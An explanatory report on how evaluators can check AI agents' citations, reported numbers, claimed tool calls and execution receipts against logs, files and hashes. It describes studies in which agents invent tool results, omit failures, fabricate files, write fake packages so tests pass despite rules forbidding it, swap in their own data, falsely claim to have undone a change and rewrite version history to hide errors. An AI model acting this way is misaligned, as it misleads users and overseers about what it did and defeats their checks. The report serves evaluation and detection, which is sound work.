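| Source | The paper's own finding | The paper's own results table | Match |

The paper contradicts the claim. The claim would still have passed a search for the number, or a search for shared words, because "frontier models" appears in the same sentence as the range. The assistant could correct the claim by changing either the group or the number.

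The same sentence begins with the claim that fewer than half of open-source models successfully generate cited reports. But in the results table, each of the three models succeeded on some queries, though fewer than half. An answer that copied the claim would match the paper's text but misreport its result, so the evaluator should check a number against the table it came from.

### How often citations lack support

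Jeong audited 4,863 citations from three models that answered open biomedical questions with search tools. About 35 of the identifiers, or 0.7 percent, were invented. A model then used titles and abstracts to judge whether the real citations supported their claims. It rated only 37.4 percent as fully supporting them, 46.7 percent as partially supporting them, and 15.9 percent as not supporting them. A second judge, from another developer, put the unsupportive share at 10.6 percent.

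An abstract can leave out the sentence that supports a claim, but a second reading of 149 citations with the full text gave almost the same rate, 16.1 percent. People without medical training flagged fewer citations than the model judges did and agreed with the judges only moderately, which is a more serious reason for doubt. Experts have not yet settled which group is closer to the truth.

In tests by Onweller and colleagues, frontier models' links worked at least 94 percent of the time and led to relevant pages at least 80 percent of the time. But the cited pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims, with GPT-5 Mini lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest. The scoring was strict, since a claim failed if the judge was uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, even those it may not have been meant to cover.

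Support fell as the agents searched more. The pages supported 79 percent of GPT-5.4's claims with a limit of 2 tool calls and 17 percent with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, support fell from 80 to 58 percent. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models lose track of facts when they combine many sources. The scoring rule may also contribute, if longer research leads to reports with more sentences for each citation.

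Other evaluations give quite different figures. Rao and colleagues report that DRBench's own test of citation accuracy scored OpenAI's deep-research agent at 78 percent and Claude with search at 94 percent. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DRBench, so the scoring rules and the choice of models probably explain more of the gap than the difficulty of the questions does. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search assistant Perplexity, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. *DeepFact* found that 27.0 percent of the claims in its test set of research reports were unsupported, not counting the errors its designers had planted.

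Models also exaggerate how closely a paper matches a question. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), researchers gave models a set of papers and asked whether anyone had already studied a given question. The models claimed 38 times that a supplied paper nearly matched the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. When the models checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. A separate checking step can catch many of these errors, though the sample is small.

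Legal research tools were an early test of whether access to real documents solves the problem, because they search a legal database before they answer. This makes wholly invented cases less likely. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues set more than 200 legal questions in advance and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a proposition. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions, a range that includes other errors as well as bad citations. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65 percent of its answers accurate. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42 percent of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. These figures describe the products as they were in 2024.

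### Numbers from the wrong experiment

When an AI agent writes a research paper, the sources for most of its numbers are its own result files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced such numbers in papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. The benchmark's developers published the agents' code, logs and result files along with the papers. Their model judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity.

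Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted failures by criterion across the judge's 540 verdicts, four for each paper. Papers failed the criteria on whether they matched the code 52 percent of the time, and those on whether their numbers could be traced 38 percent of the time. One paper, for example, claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Papers failed the criteria for overt cheating, such as writing results directly into the code, about 1 percent of the time.

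They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, without seeing the verdicts of the automatic checker they had built.

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| In the files, but from the wrong source | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| A setting or an extraction error, not a result | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but described something other than what the agent claimed. That is 89 percent, or 81 percent after weighting for how the numbers were sampled. In one case, an agent reported the score of an older comparison method as the score of its own. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as the average of three. Two annotators agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, although both were on the research team.

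The obvious automatic test is to search the files for the reported value. Depending on the sample, this test accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. As a control, Alfaqeeh and colleagues made numbers wrong by adding 7 to the last digit, and 88 percent of the altered numbers also matched something in the files.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly misattributed real results and rarely invented them. Their control weakens that conclusion, because 88 percent of deliberately wrong numbers had a match somewhere. Most invented numbers would too, and could be labeled "wrong source". At that rate, chance alone would produce about 47 matches among the 53 numbers. Some matches look meaningful, such as the score from the comparison method, but others look coincidental, such as a reported multiplier of 1.57 whose only match was a recorded time of 1.57 seconds. The labels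 are good evidence that the 53 numbers lacked support, but much weaker evidence of how the agents came to write them.

The automatic checker looks for a match in meaning as well as in value. It takes the set C of words around the number in the paper and the set E of words that identify an entry in the files, and computes

score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

If C has six words, E has four and they share three, the score is 3/√(7 × 6), or 0.46. The checker certifies a number if its best entry scores at least 0.12 and beats the best scores of ten slightly different values. One agent reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the number.

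Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a third of all traceable numbers. In the papers set aside for the final test, an estimated 57 percent of the numbers it left uncertified were also traceable, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a number but not evidence that it is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised 95 percent of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. On claims not used in tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

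The checker also showed that an agent could get a good integrity score on the benchmark even if the checker certified few of its numbers. It certified 76 percent of one OpenAI agent's numbers, 63 percent of another's, and between 8 and 17 percent for each of the other seven agents. One of those seven, built on Claude Opus 5.5, had about the same integrity score as the second OpenAI agent, but the checker certified only 14 percent of its numbers. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper for tracing numbers, so an agent could score well by getting its main numbers right.

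### Correct citations and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal influence on the statement. A model can write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a document that contains the same fact. The answer looks the same as if the model had used the document, so to test faithfulness an evaluator has to change the input and run the model again.

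One way to test whether a document affected an answer is to remove it and run the prompt again. If the answer changes more than it does when the same prompt is repeated, the document mattered. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies this test to a model that forecasts events from news articles, removing one article at a time in 1,303 trials. Changes in the forecast were only weakly related to changes in the written reasoning (rank correlation 0.215), so the reasoning was a poor guide to which articles had mattered. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have drawn the same fact from another document or from memory after the first document was removed.

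Altering the documents gives a clearer result. Suppose the documents and the answer both give 1932 as the year a bridge opened. The evaluator changes the year to 1957 throughout the documents, including their titles, and asks again. If the model answers 1957, it used the documents. If it still answers 1932, it probably relied on memory. If it gives both years or neither, the result is inconclusive. The test doesn't work if the question contains the year.

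Abbas, Zia and Windridge ran this test on six small open models in *Cited but Unused* (2026). Between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of those claims still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims that came from the documents. An earlier version of the test left the titles unchanged, so a model could read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". This roughly doubled the measured rates.

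The rate also depends on how far the evaluator moves the date. For one model, it was 4.6 percent when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model may read a document and reject an absurd date, so keeping the old value doesn't prove that it ignored the document. The largest model gave both dates and objected to the source in about a quarter of cases.

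Abbas and colleagues also found that a standard support checker could not distinguish claims the model made from memory from claims it based on the documents. They argue that no such checker could, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a fair point about ordinary use, but in this experiment the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory. A good checker should have detected the contradiction, so the result partly reflects a weak checker.

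In a different test, Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from a model's answer into another document and ran the model again to see whether it would now cite that document. When the document was relevant but previously uncited, the model cited it in 57 percent of the cases where it repeated the statement. With a random document, the figure was 12 percent.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the cartoon instead. Citations moved in this way for 9.1 to 14.8 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. They also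 showed that the test needs a control. Documents that the model already cited for another statement were still cited 79 to 90 percent of the time after the change, but they were cited 100 percent of the time without it, so the high rate does not show that the added words attracted citations.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered document does contain the words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the documents. The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but not that the original citation was unfaithful.

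These tests all require access to the model and its documents. Someone with only the finished answer can check whether a citation is correct, but not whether it is faithful. Even a signed receipt showing which passage the model received would not show that the answer depended on that passage.

### Whether existence checks pick the easy target

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references was "simplistic" and went after "low-hanging fruit". He thinks the more important problem is inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations, which "we are far from being able to even detect". He also objected that the audit counted all references alike. Hosseini and David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the National Institutes of Health, distinguish citations that a paper's conclusions depend on, which function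 as data, from citations that matter less.

Jeong's figures support Hosseini on the size of the problem. Even under the more lenient judge, there were about 14 unsupportive citations for every invented one. Those citations came from agents with search tools, though, so the ratio would be lower for models that write references from memory.

Counting non-existent references is useful because people can do it at scale. The *Lancet* audit could cover so many references because a lookup needs little more than a title and an identifier. To check support, someone has to obtain the full text, find the passage and judge it, and Jeong's two judges differed by a third on the same task. Hosseini's remark about detection is too pessimistic now that model judges can flag many unsupportive citations, but they disagree too often for anyone to accuse an author on their verdicts alone. Maxim Topaz, who led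 the audit, agrees that penalties should depend on the role of a reference. He favours retraction if fabricated references are central to a paper's conclusions and correction if they are incidental. An editor with limited time can use the same distinction by checking that every reference exists and reading the cited passages for those the conclusions depend on.

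## Checking that a reported test or tool call took place

A number can appear in an agent's result files because the agent ran the experiment, or because it typed the number into the file. To tell which happened, an evaluator has to compare the answer with the harness's execution log. The comparison has four steps:

1. List every action the answer claims, including those it only implies. "The tests pass" implies a test run, and "the file has no duplicates" implies a search of the file.
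2. Match each action to an event in the log.
3. Compare the reported result with the logged one.
4. Rerun whatever can be rerun.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program accept every date format on a hospital's list. The agent replies that it has updated the program, that all 212 tests passed and that the March records loaded without errors. The log contains a failed request for the hospital's list, a run of all 212 tests in which 3 failed, a change to the program, and a run of the 41 date tests, which passed.

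| In the answer | In the log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "all 212 tests passed" | 209 of 212 passed before the change, and only 41 tests ran after it | Invented result |
| "the March records loaded without errors" | No such event | Invented call |
| Nothing about the hospital's list | The request for the list failed | Omission |

An invented call is a claimed action that never took place. An invented result is one the answer reports for an action that failed or returned something else. An omission is a failure that the answer leaves out. Checking the answer's claims against the log reveals only invented calls and results, so the evaluator also has to check whether the answer mentions each failure in the log. The omission may be the most serious fault here, because the agent apparently guessed which formats the hospital uses.

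The evaluator should look for an action under other names before concluding that the agent invented it. For example, the agent may have loaded the March records from inside a script whose title doesn't mention them.

### What a log entry establishes

A command's name does not show what the command did. Repo2Run, an agent system that prepares software projects for testing, treats a project as ready once a command has found the tests, without executing them. Matter (2026) points out in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* that the tests may still fail to run. A hasty reader of the log could mistake that command for a passing test run. Matter also cites figures from SetupX, a similar system, where 90 percent of projects passed a check that looks for missing packages without running any code, but only 38 percent passed when the packages were loaded.

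If an answer describes the present state of something, the evaluator can inspect that state directly. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without touching the existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway. When the developer objected, it claimed to have undone the change and reported that a comparison of the old and new files showed no differences. The change was still there, and rerunning the comparison would have revealed it.

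Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures in public bug reports about coding tools and rated 326 of them high or critical. The collection can't be used to estimate how often agents make false reports, because it contains only failures that users noticed and wrote up. In one case, an agent fabricated a project's version history to conceal its errors. Developers often consult that history to see what happened, but an agent with ordinary access to the project can rewrite it.

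Software can do some of the rerunning. *FabScore* presents a system that extracts each numerical result and figure label from a research paper, then has a coding agent check each one by reading and running the accompanying code. Human reviewers confirmed 98.6 percent of the fabrications it reported. This precision figure doesn't measure how many fabrications the system missed.

A successful rerun shows that the result can be obtained, but it doesn't prove that the agent ran the check, because an agent may write "all tests passed" without running the tests and happen to be right. A rerun may also give a different result even when the agent did run the check, since a live web page can change and a random process can vary.

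### How often agents report tools they never called

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, by Bhaskar Gurram, applies this kind of comparison to 33,583 runs of 13 agents. The agents handled requests about weather, calendars, medical records and shopping by calling simulated tools. Most tools always return the same result for the same request, so Gurram could work out the correct result for each task. To check the logs, Gurram repeated 10,396 of the recorded calls and got the same results every time, except for the running dates in forecasts.

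For 2,150 of the runs, Gurram's fabrication rule flagged answers that claimed a tool action or result with no tool output to support the claim. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged every run that had no tool call.

| Model | Runs without a tool call | Flagged by the rule | Fabricated according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 95.0% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
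| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.0% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| o3-mini | 12.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.0% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

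Most of these fabrications came from a fault in the harness. The model was supposed to write an action, wait for the result and then write a final answer. But the harness didn't stop the model after the action, and it checked for a final answer before it checked for an action. If the model wrote both in one response, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the action. The answer then contained the result the model had predicted. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call. A harness that stops the model after each action would prevent most such cases.

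The harness doesn't explain everything, because the models differed from one another in what they did after their actions went unexecuted. According to the judge, GPT-4.1-mini claimed a result in 28 of the 30 runs in which it made no tool call, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 29 of 120. But a model's rate in this table is a poor guide to how it would behave elsewhere. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 percent of runs with this harness and in 93.5 percent with native function calling, an interface in which the model sends its calls as structured data rather than ordinary text.

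The figures for the four open models (Hermes and the three Qwen models) are less certain than the others because Gurram no longer had their step logs and had to rely on their final answers and step counts. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

The simulated tools seem to matter less. In a small trial of four OpenAI models on a different set of 80 tasks, the models gave a confident answer without any successful tool call in 13.8 percent of runs with simulated tools and 11.6 percent with real ones.

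### Scoring the answer and scoring the log

Many benchmarks score an agent by comparing its final answer with a stored reference text. In the benchmark that Gurram studied, the references described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and did not contain the solution. The usual text-matching rule accepted an answer if it contained the opening of the reference or one of its first longer words, so an answer containing "weather" could pass even if it gave the wrong temperature.

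Gurram replaced this rule with a program that checks four things:

- The required tools ran.
- They ran with the right arguments.
- If the task was to change something, such as a booking, the change took place.
- The answer contains the required values, and each value comes from the correct tool result or follows from it by simple arithmetic.

On the same 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4 percent under text matching and 5.6 percent under the log check. It had executed no tool in 94 percent of those runs, but its answers mentioned the right city or event. The seven models with suitable logs scored between 52.6 and 74.2 percent under text matching, and between 5.6 and 77.1 percent under the log check. The two rankings were only weakly related (Kendall's tau 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

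People who see only the answer can make the same mistake. Three annotators labelled 100 runs using the same descriptive references, and all three agreed on 91. On the 85 runs that the program could also check, it disagreed with the annotators' majority 18 times. The correct tool results supported the program in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none, and the other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had executed no tool but described a plausible result. The annotators' close agreement therefore did not show that their labels were correct. One person settled the disagreements, and Gurram had developed the program partly on the same data, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison independently.

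Another of Gurram's experiments shows why an evaluator has to compare the arguments of a call as well as its name. After the model wrote its first call, Gurram changed one argument, for example from London to Manchester, so the agent received real output for the wrong city. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. In the runs where every call executed without an error, it rose from 26.3 to 71.0 percent.

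A panel of three model judges that read only the answers showed an increase of 2.5 percentage points on the same pairs, while text matching showed a decrease of 3.2 points. An answer about Manchester looks much like an answer about London, and its numbers match a tool result in the log.

Comparing numbers alone also produces false alarms. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer if it contained a number found in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, it did so 62 times. Without the monitor, the model got only 24 percent of those tasks wrong, compared with 56 percent of all tasks. The false alarms arose partly because the monitor treated list numbering and parts of dates as results.

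### Correcting a rate for the detector's errors

Gurram calls the flagged rates lower bounds because the rule misses many fabrications. Measured against the judge, its precision was 96.4 percent, meaning that nearly all flagged runs were fabricated. Its recall was 66.3 percent, meaning that it flagged about two thirds of the fabricated runs. An evaluator who has both figures can correct a flagged rate:

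corrected rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

The rule flagged 77 of Gemini-2.0-Flash's 200 runs, or 38.5 percent. About 74 of those should be real fabrications (77 × 0.964). If those 74 are 66.3 percent of all fabrications, the total is about 112 runs, or 56 percent of the 200.

The correction assumes that the rule has the same error rates on every model, but the judge's labels show that they vary. The judge found fabrication in 65.5 percent of Gemini-2.0-Flash's runs, well above the corrected 56 percent. For Hermes, the formula raises 42.5 percent to 62 percent, but the judge found only 48.5 percent. Part of the difference arises because the judge's rates exclude answers that consist only of placeholders. Using the 73.0 percent recall for that narrower definition gives 51 percent for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 56 percent for Hermes, which still don't match the judge's rates.

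The formula therefore works better for a total across many models than for a single model. To correct one model's rate, an evaluator should label a sample of that model's own runs. The precision and recall also depend on the judge's labels being right, and Gurram calls those labels provisional until people have checked them.

### Tasks that nobody can complete honestly

An evaluator can avoid much of this work by giving the agent an impossible task, such as reading a file that doesn't exist. Any report of the file's contents is then unfounded, whatever the log contains.

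Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 such tasks. They broke the tools for reading files, supplied files without the necessary information, or asked for documents that the agent couldn't download. They define "upward deception" with a function Φ that is 1 if the goal g appears to have been met and 0 if it doesn't. It occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

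where R is the agent's final report and τ is the full record of what it did. In other words, the report looks like a success and the record doesn't. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require any intent to deceive, and it covers invented calls, invented results and omissions alike.

| Obstacle | What counted against the agent | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tool for reading the file | Answering without mentioning the failure or another source | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
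| File without the necessary information | Answering without mentioning the gap or another source | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| Unreadable file with a similar one beside it | Using the similar file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| No tool for downloading the file | Not mentioning that the download failed | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
| File that does not exist online | Not mentioning that the download failed | 60.7% | 0.0–82.5% |

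Some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and then analysed it. They did this without indicating that the content was made up in 22.3 percent of the tasks with no download tool and 45.0 percent of those where the file did not exist. A user who checked only that the file was there would miss the fabrication, but the log would contain a command that wrote the file and none that downloaded it.

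GPT-5 also often wrote such files, but it usually labelled them as synthetic and so did much better on this measure. In 62.5 percent of tasks where the file-reading tool was broken, however, it did not mention the failure.

The logs also contain clear examples of invented results. In one, an agent's search for the dose of a blood thinner ended with "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave the user a specific dose.

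These tasks partly measure how closely a model follows the required answer format. Many of them required a choice from a list or a fixed data format, which leaves no obvious place to report a failure. When Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement for three of the models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent, from 95.0 to 72.5 percent and from 87.5 to 52.5 percent. Telling the same models not to guess and to report problems cut their rates from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent. Developers who need structured output can include a field for "could not complete".

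### When the log agrees with the answer

Matter's study covers a harder case, in which the tests do run and pass. Matter built small software projects that depend on a code package the agent can't obtain, for instance because it is on a company server the agent can't reach. The tests can pass only if the agent writes a fake package in its place or changes the tests. The report "All tests passed" then matches the log, but the passing tests don't show that the software works.

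In the first experiments, agents in Repo2Run and SetupX wrote a fake package in almost every run, and both harnesses usually recorded a success. Matter then added a rule to SetupX's prompt that prohibited substitutes and required the agent to report that the project could not be set up. Agents still wrote a fake package in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. Some quoted the rule just before breaking it. One described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

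To see what would work, Matter built a simpler agent and tried different combinations of rules and a tool for reporting problems, running each combination 16 times per model.

| Condition | Fake packages, Qwen3.5-Plus | Fake packages, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool only | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
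| Policy that names fake packages | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that names fake packages, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule, reporting tool and an end to the run after a report | 0 | 0 |

The direct rule alone stopped most of the fake packages from Qwen3.5-Plus, but it didn't lead to honest reports. In the 13 runs without a fake package, the agent kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. With the reporting tool and the automatic stop added, 15 of 16 runs ended in a report that setup was impossible. Under every condition, agents always completed a comparable project that could be set up.

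The same countermeasures didn't transfer easily. In Repo2Run, agents still got the tests to pass in all 16 runs when Matter added the rule and the reporting option to the existing prompt. The number fell to 0 only after Matter changed how the agent called tools and replaced the prompt with one that emphasized passing tests less. In SetupX, changing how the agent called tools was enough.

With 16 runs on two impossible projects, small differences between the conditions mean little. Matter counted a run as cheating whenever the tests passed at the end, whatever the agent wrote in its final message, so the numbers measure how often agents made fake packages, not how often they hid them. An agent that makes a fake package and tells the user about it has broken a rule but hasn't made a false report.

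### Developers' tests of newer models

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes how the company tested the model, includes a test of what a model does when it lacks the means to carry out a request. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8 percent of these cases, compared with 35.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0 percent for Opus 4.6. The earlier models often made up tool calls and their results, as if a database or command line had responded. Mythos Preview typically replied that it didn't have the tool and offered an alternative. When the prompt referred to a missing attachment or contained an unfilled placeholder, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything 93.8 percent of the time.

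This is a large improvement, although about one in seven cases of the first kind still involved an invention. Progress was not steady, since the newer of the two earlier models did worse than the older one.

False reports also turned up in a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists failures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. In one, the model claimed to be monitoring pull requests (proposed changes to a program) when it wasn't. In another, it made up a check of which model had produced a transcript. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

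OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports how often a model went beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result doesn't establish that Astra's reports are accurate, because a model could stay within its limits and still falsely report success.

OpenAI also reports in Astra's system card that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly means that an observer is less able to detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. This makes a log outside the model's control more valuable, since evaluators can rely less on the model's own reasoning to find out what happened.

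### Whether a paper is enough without its logs

Reviewers of a research paper usually see even less than an agent's user does, because they get only the finished text and perhaps the code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests how much this hinders reviewers with two systems that carry out and write up machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

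They looked at four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, choosing flattering measures, and reporting only the experiments that came out best on the test data. For each fault they collected 200 projects, half of them with the fault. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each project as having the fault or not, first from the paper alone and then from the paper with the logs and code.

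| Fault | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Flattering measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Half of the projects had the fault, and from the paper alone the model did no better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The logs and code helped most with leaked data, where the fault is in the code that divides the data. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah created some of the projects with this fault by altering the code and logs by hand, and such edits may be easier to find than a mistake an agent makes by itself.

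Even with everything available, the model wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects. If 10 of 100 papers had a fault, it would flag about 8 of them along with 27 sound ones. Its flags could help an editor decide which papers to examine but wouldn't justify rejecting one. Model judges can do better on other kinds of log. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had models examine whether agents had earned their passing scores. The models' verdicts matched those of two human reviewers in all 31 cases where the reviewers agreed with each other.

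The detection test in the study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah doesn't show whether reviewers can spot fabricated data from a paper alone, because fabricated data was not one of the four faults tested and no human reviewers took part. The study is sometimes taken to be about fabricated data. When Shah presented it at a conference in May 2026, Library Learning Space (2026) reported that both systems had engaged in "making up data".

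Another part of the study did uncover made-up data, through scores that should have been impossible. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah had secretly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the labels in the test data, so a method run on this data could be expected to score at most about 80 or 70 percent, respectively. Three papers from The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent and a fourth reported 97.48 percent. The logs and code showed that the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated. It did this in 5 of its 20 runs, and Agent Laboratory did so in 2 of its 20.

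According to Agent Laboratory's logs, the reason for not using the data as supplied was to speed up training or prototyping, which is legitimate if the paper discloses the change. Neither of its two papers did, and some papers from The AI Scientist v2 didn't either. These are omissions, in the terms used for agents' answers. The scores may have been accurate for the data the system used, but a reader would assume they applied to the data the researchers had supplied.

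A reviewer who didn't know the labels had been flipped would have had little reason to question a score of 79 percent from the wrong data, and only the logs or code could reveal the substitution. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code with papers that AI systems produce, but many developers don't yet release both. Of the 24 automated research systems that Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined in *Autonomous Research Agents*, developers had released code for 83 percent, but had released execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run for only 38 percent.

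## Checking signatures, hashes and execution receipts

A reader who gets an execution trace still needs to know that nobody has edited it since the harness wrote it. Hashes and signatures can show this, but only if someone checks them.

### What each kind of string can prove

A DOI has no check digit, which is a digit that software can calculate from the others to catch mistakes.

An ISBN-13, the number that identifies a book, does have a check digit. To test 978-0-306-40615-7, an evaluator multiplies the first twelve digits by 1 and 3 in turn and adds up the results:

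9 + 21 + 8 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 6 + 12 + 0 + 18 + 1 + 15 = 93

The check digit is the digit that brings the sum to a multiple of ten. Here that is 7, so the number passes. If a model picks the last digit at random, the number passes one time in ten.

A number that fails the test is wrong. The test catches any single wrong digit but misses some swaps of neighbouring digits. Exchanging the 6 and 1 gives 978-0-306-40165-7, whose sum is 83, so 7 is still the correct check digit. The rule is also public, so a model that can run a line of code can add a correct check digit to any twelve made-up digits. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the book exists.

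A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, and any such string is well-formed. To test a hash, the evaluator recomputes it from the file. An invented hash would match with odds of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A match shows that the file is the one somebody hashed, but not that its contents are true, because an agent can make up a results file and supply the correct hash of it.

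A shortened hash is weaker evidence than a full one. The fictional coding agent gave its hash as 9f2c…e71b, which shows eight characters. Eight made-up characters would match the real ones by chance about once in 4.3 billion times, so checking them would almost certainly expose a hash that was simply invented. But someone who wanted to pass off a different file could try a few billion trivial changes to it until those eight characters matched.

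Git, the most common system for recording changes to software, identifies each saved change (a commit) by a hash, often shortened to seven characters. In a project with a million commits, an invented seven-character hash would match a real commit about once in 270 attempts, so the evaluator should open the commit and compare its contents with the agent's description. Even with a full hash, the evaluator can see only what the project's history now contains, and Al Hasan and Biswas recorded a case in which an agent fabricated that history.

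A keyed signature is the only string here that depends on a secret. For example, HMAC-SHA256, a common message authentication code, produces a tag that a model without the key can only guess. But the person verifying the tag needs the same key and could use it to make new tags. Ed25519 avoids this by signing with a private key and verifying with a public one, so an outside reader can check the signature directly. For an HMAC tag, that reader has to trust the key holder's word.

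| String | Test | Chance that an invented one passes | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | None without a lookup | Certain, if well-formed | Nothing |
| ISBN-13 | Check digit | 1 in 10 with a random last digit | The digits fit the rule |
| SHA-256 hash | Compute it again from the file | 1 in 2²⁵⁶ | The file is the one somebody hashed |
| HMAC-SHA256 tag | Compute it again with the key | 1 in 2²⁵⁶ | A key holder's software produced the tag for this text |

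### Invented identifiers and sign-off lines

There are few published measurements of how often models invent hashes, signatures or commit identifiers. Viktoria Evdokimova, a product manager at Explyt, which builds a coding agent, describes agents' reports that name a branch, quote a commit hash, add a test count and end with "done". She points out that the commit, if it exists, is in the project's Git records, not in the chat window. Hers is one practitioner's account and gives no rate. Image models that reproduce watermarks are a related case, but they don't help estimate that rate.

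There is also little evidence on invented sign-off lines, although these are even easier to write. Linux developers end the description of a change with lines such as "Tested-by" or "Reviewed-by" and a person's name. A contributor adds "Signed-off-by" to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement about their right to submit the code. Each line is a claim about what a named person did, so an evaluator can't test it by calculation and has to find that person's own message or ask them.

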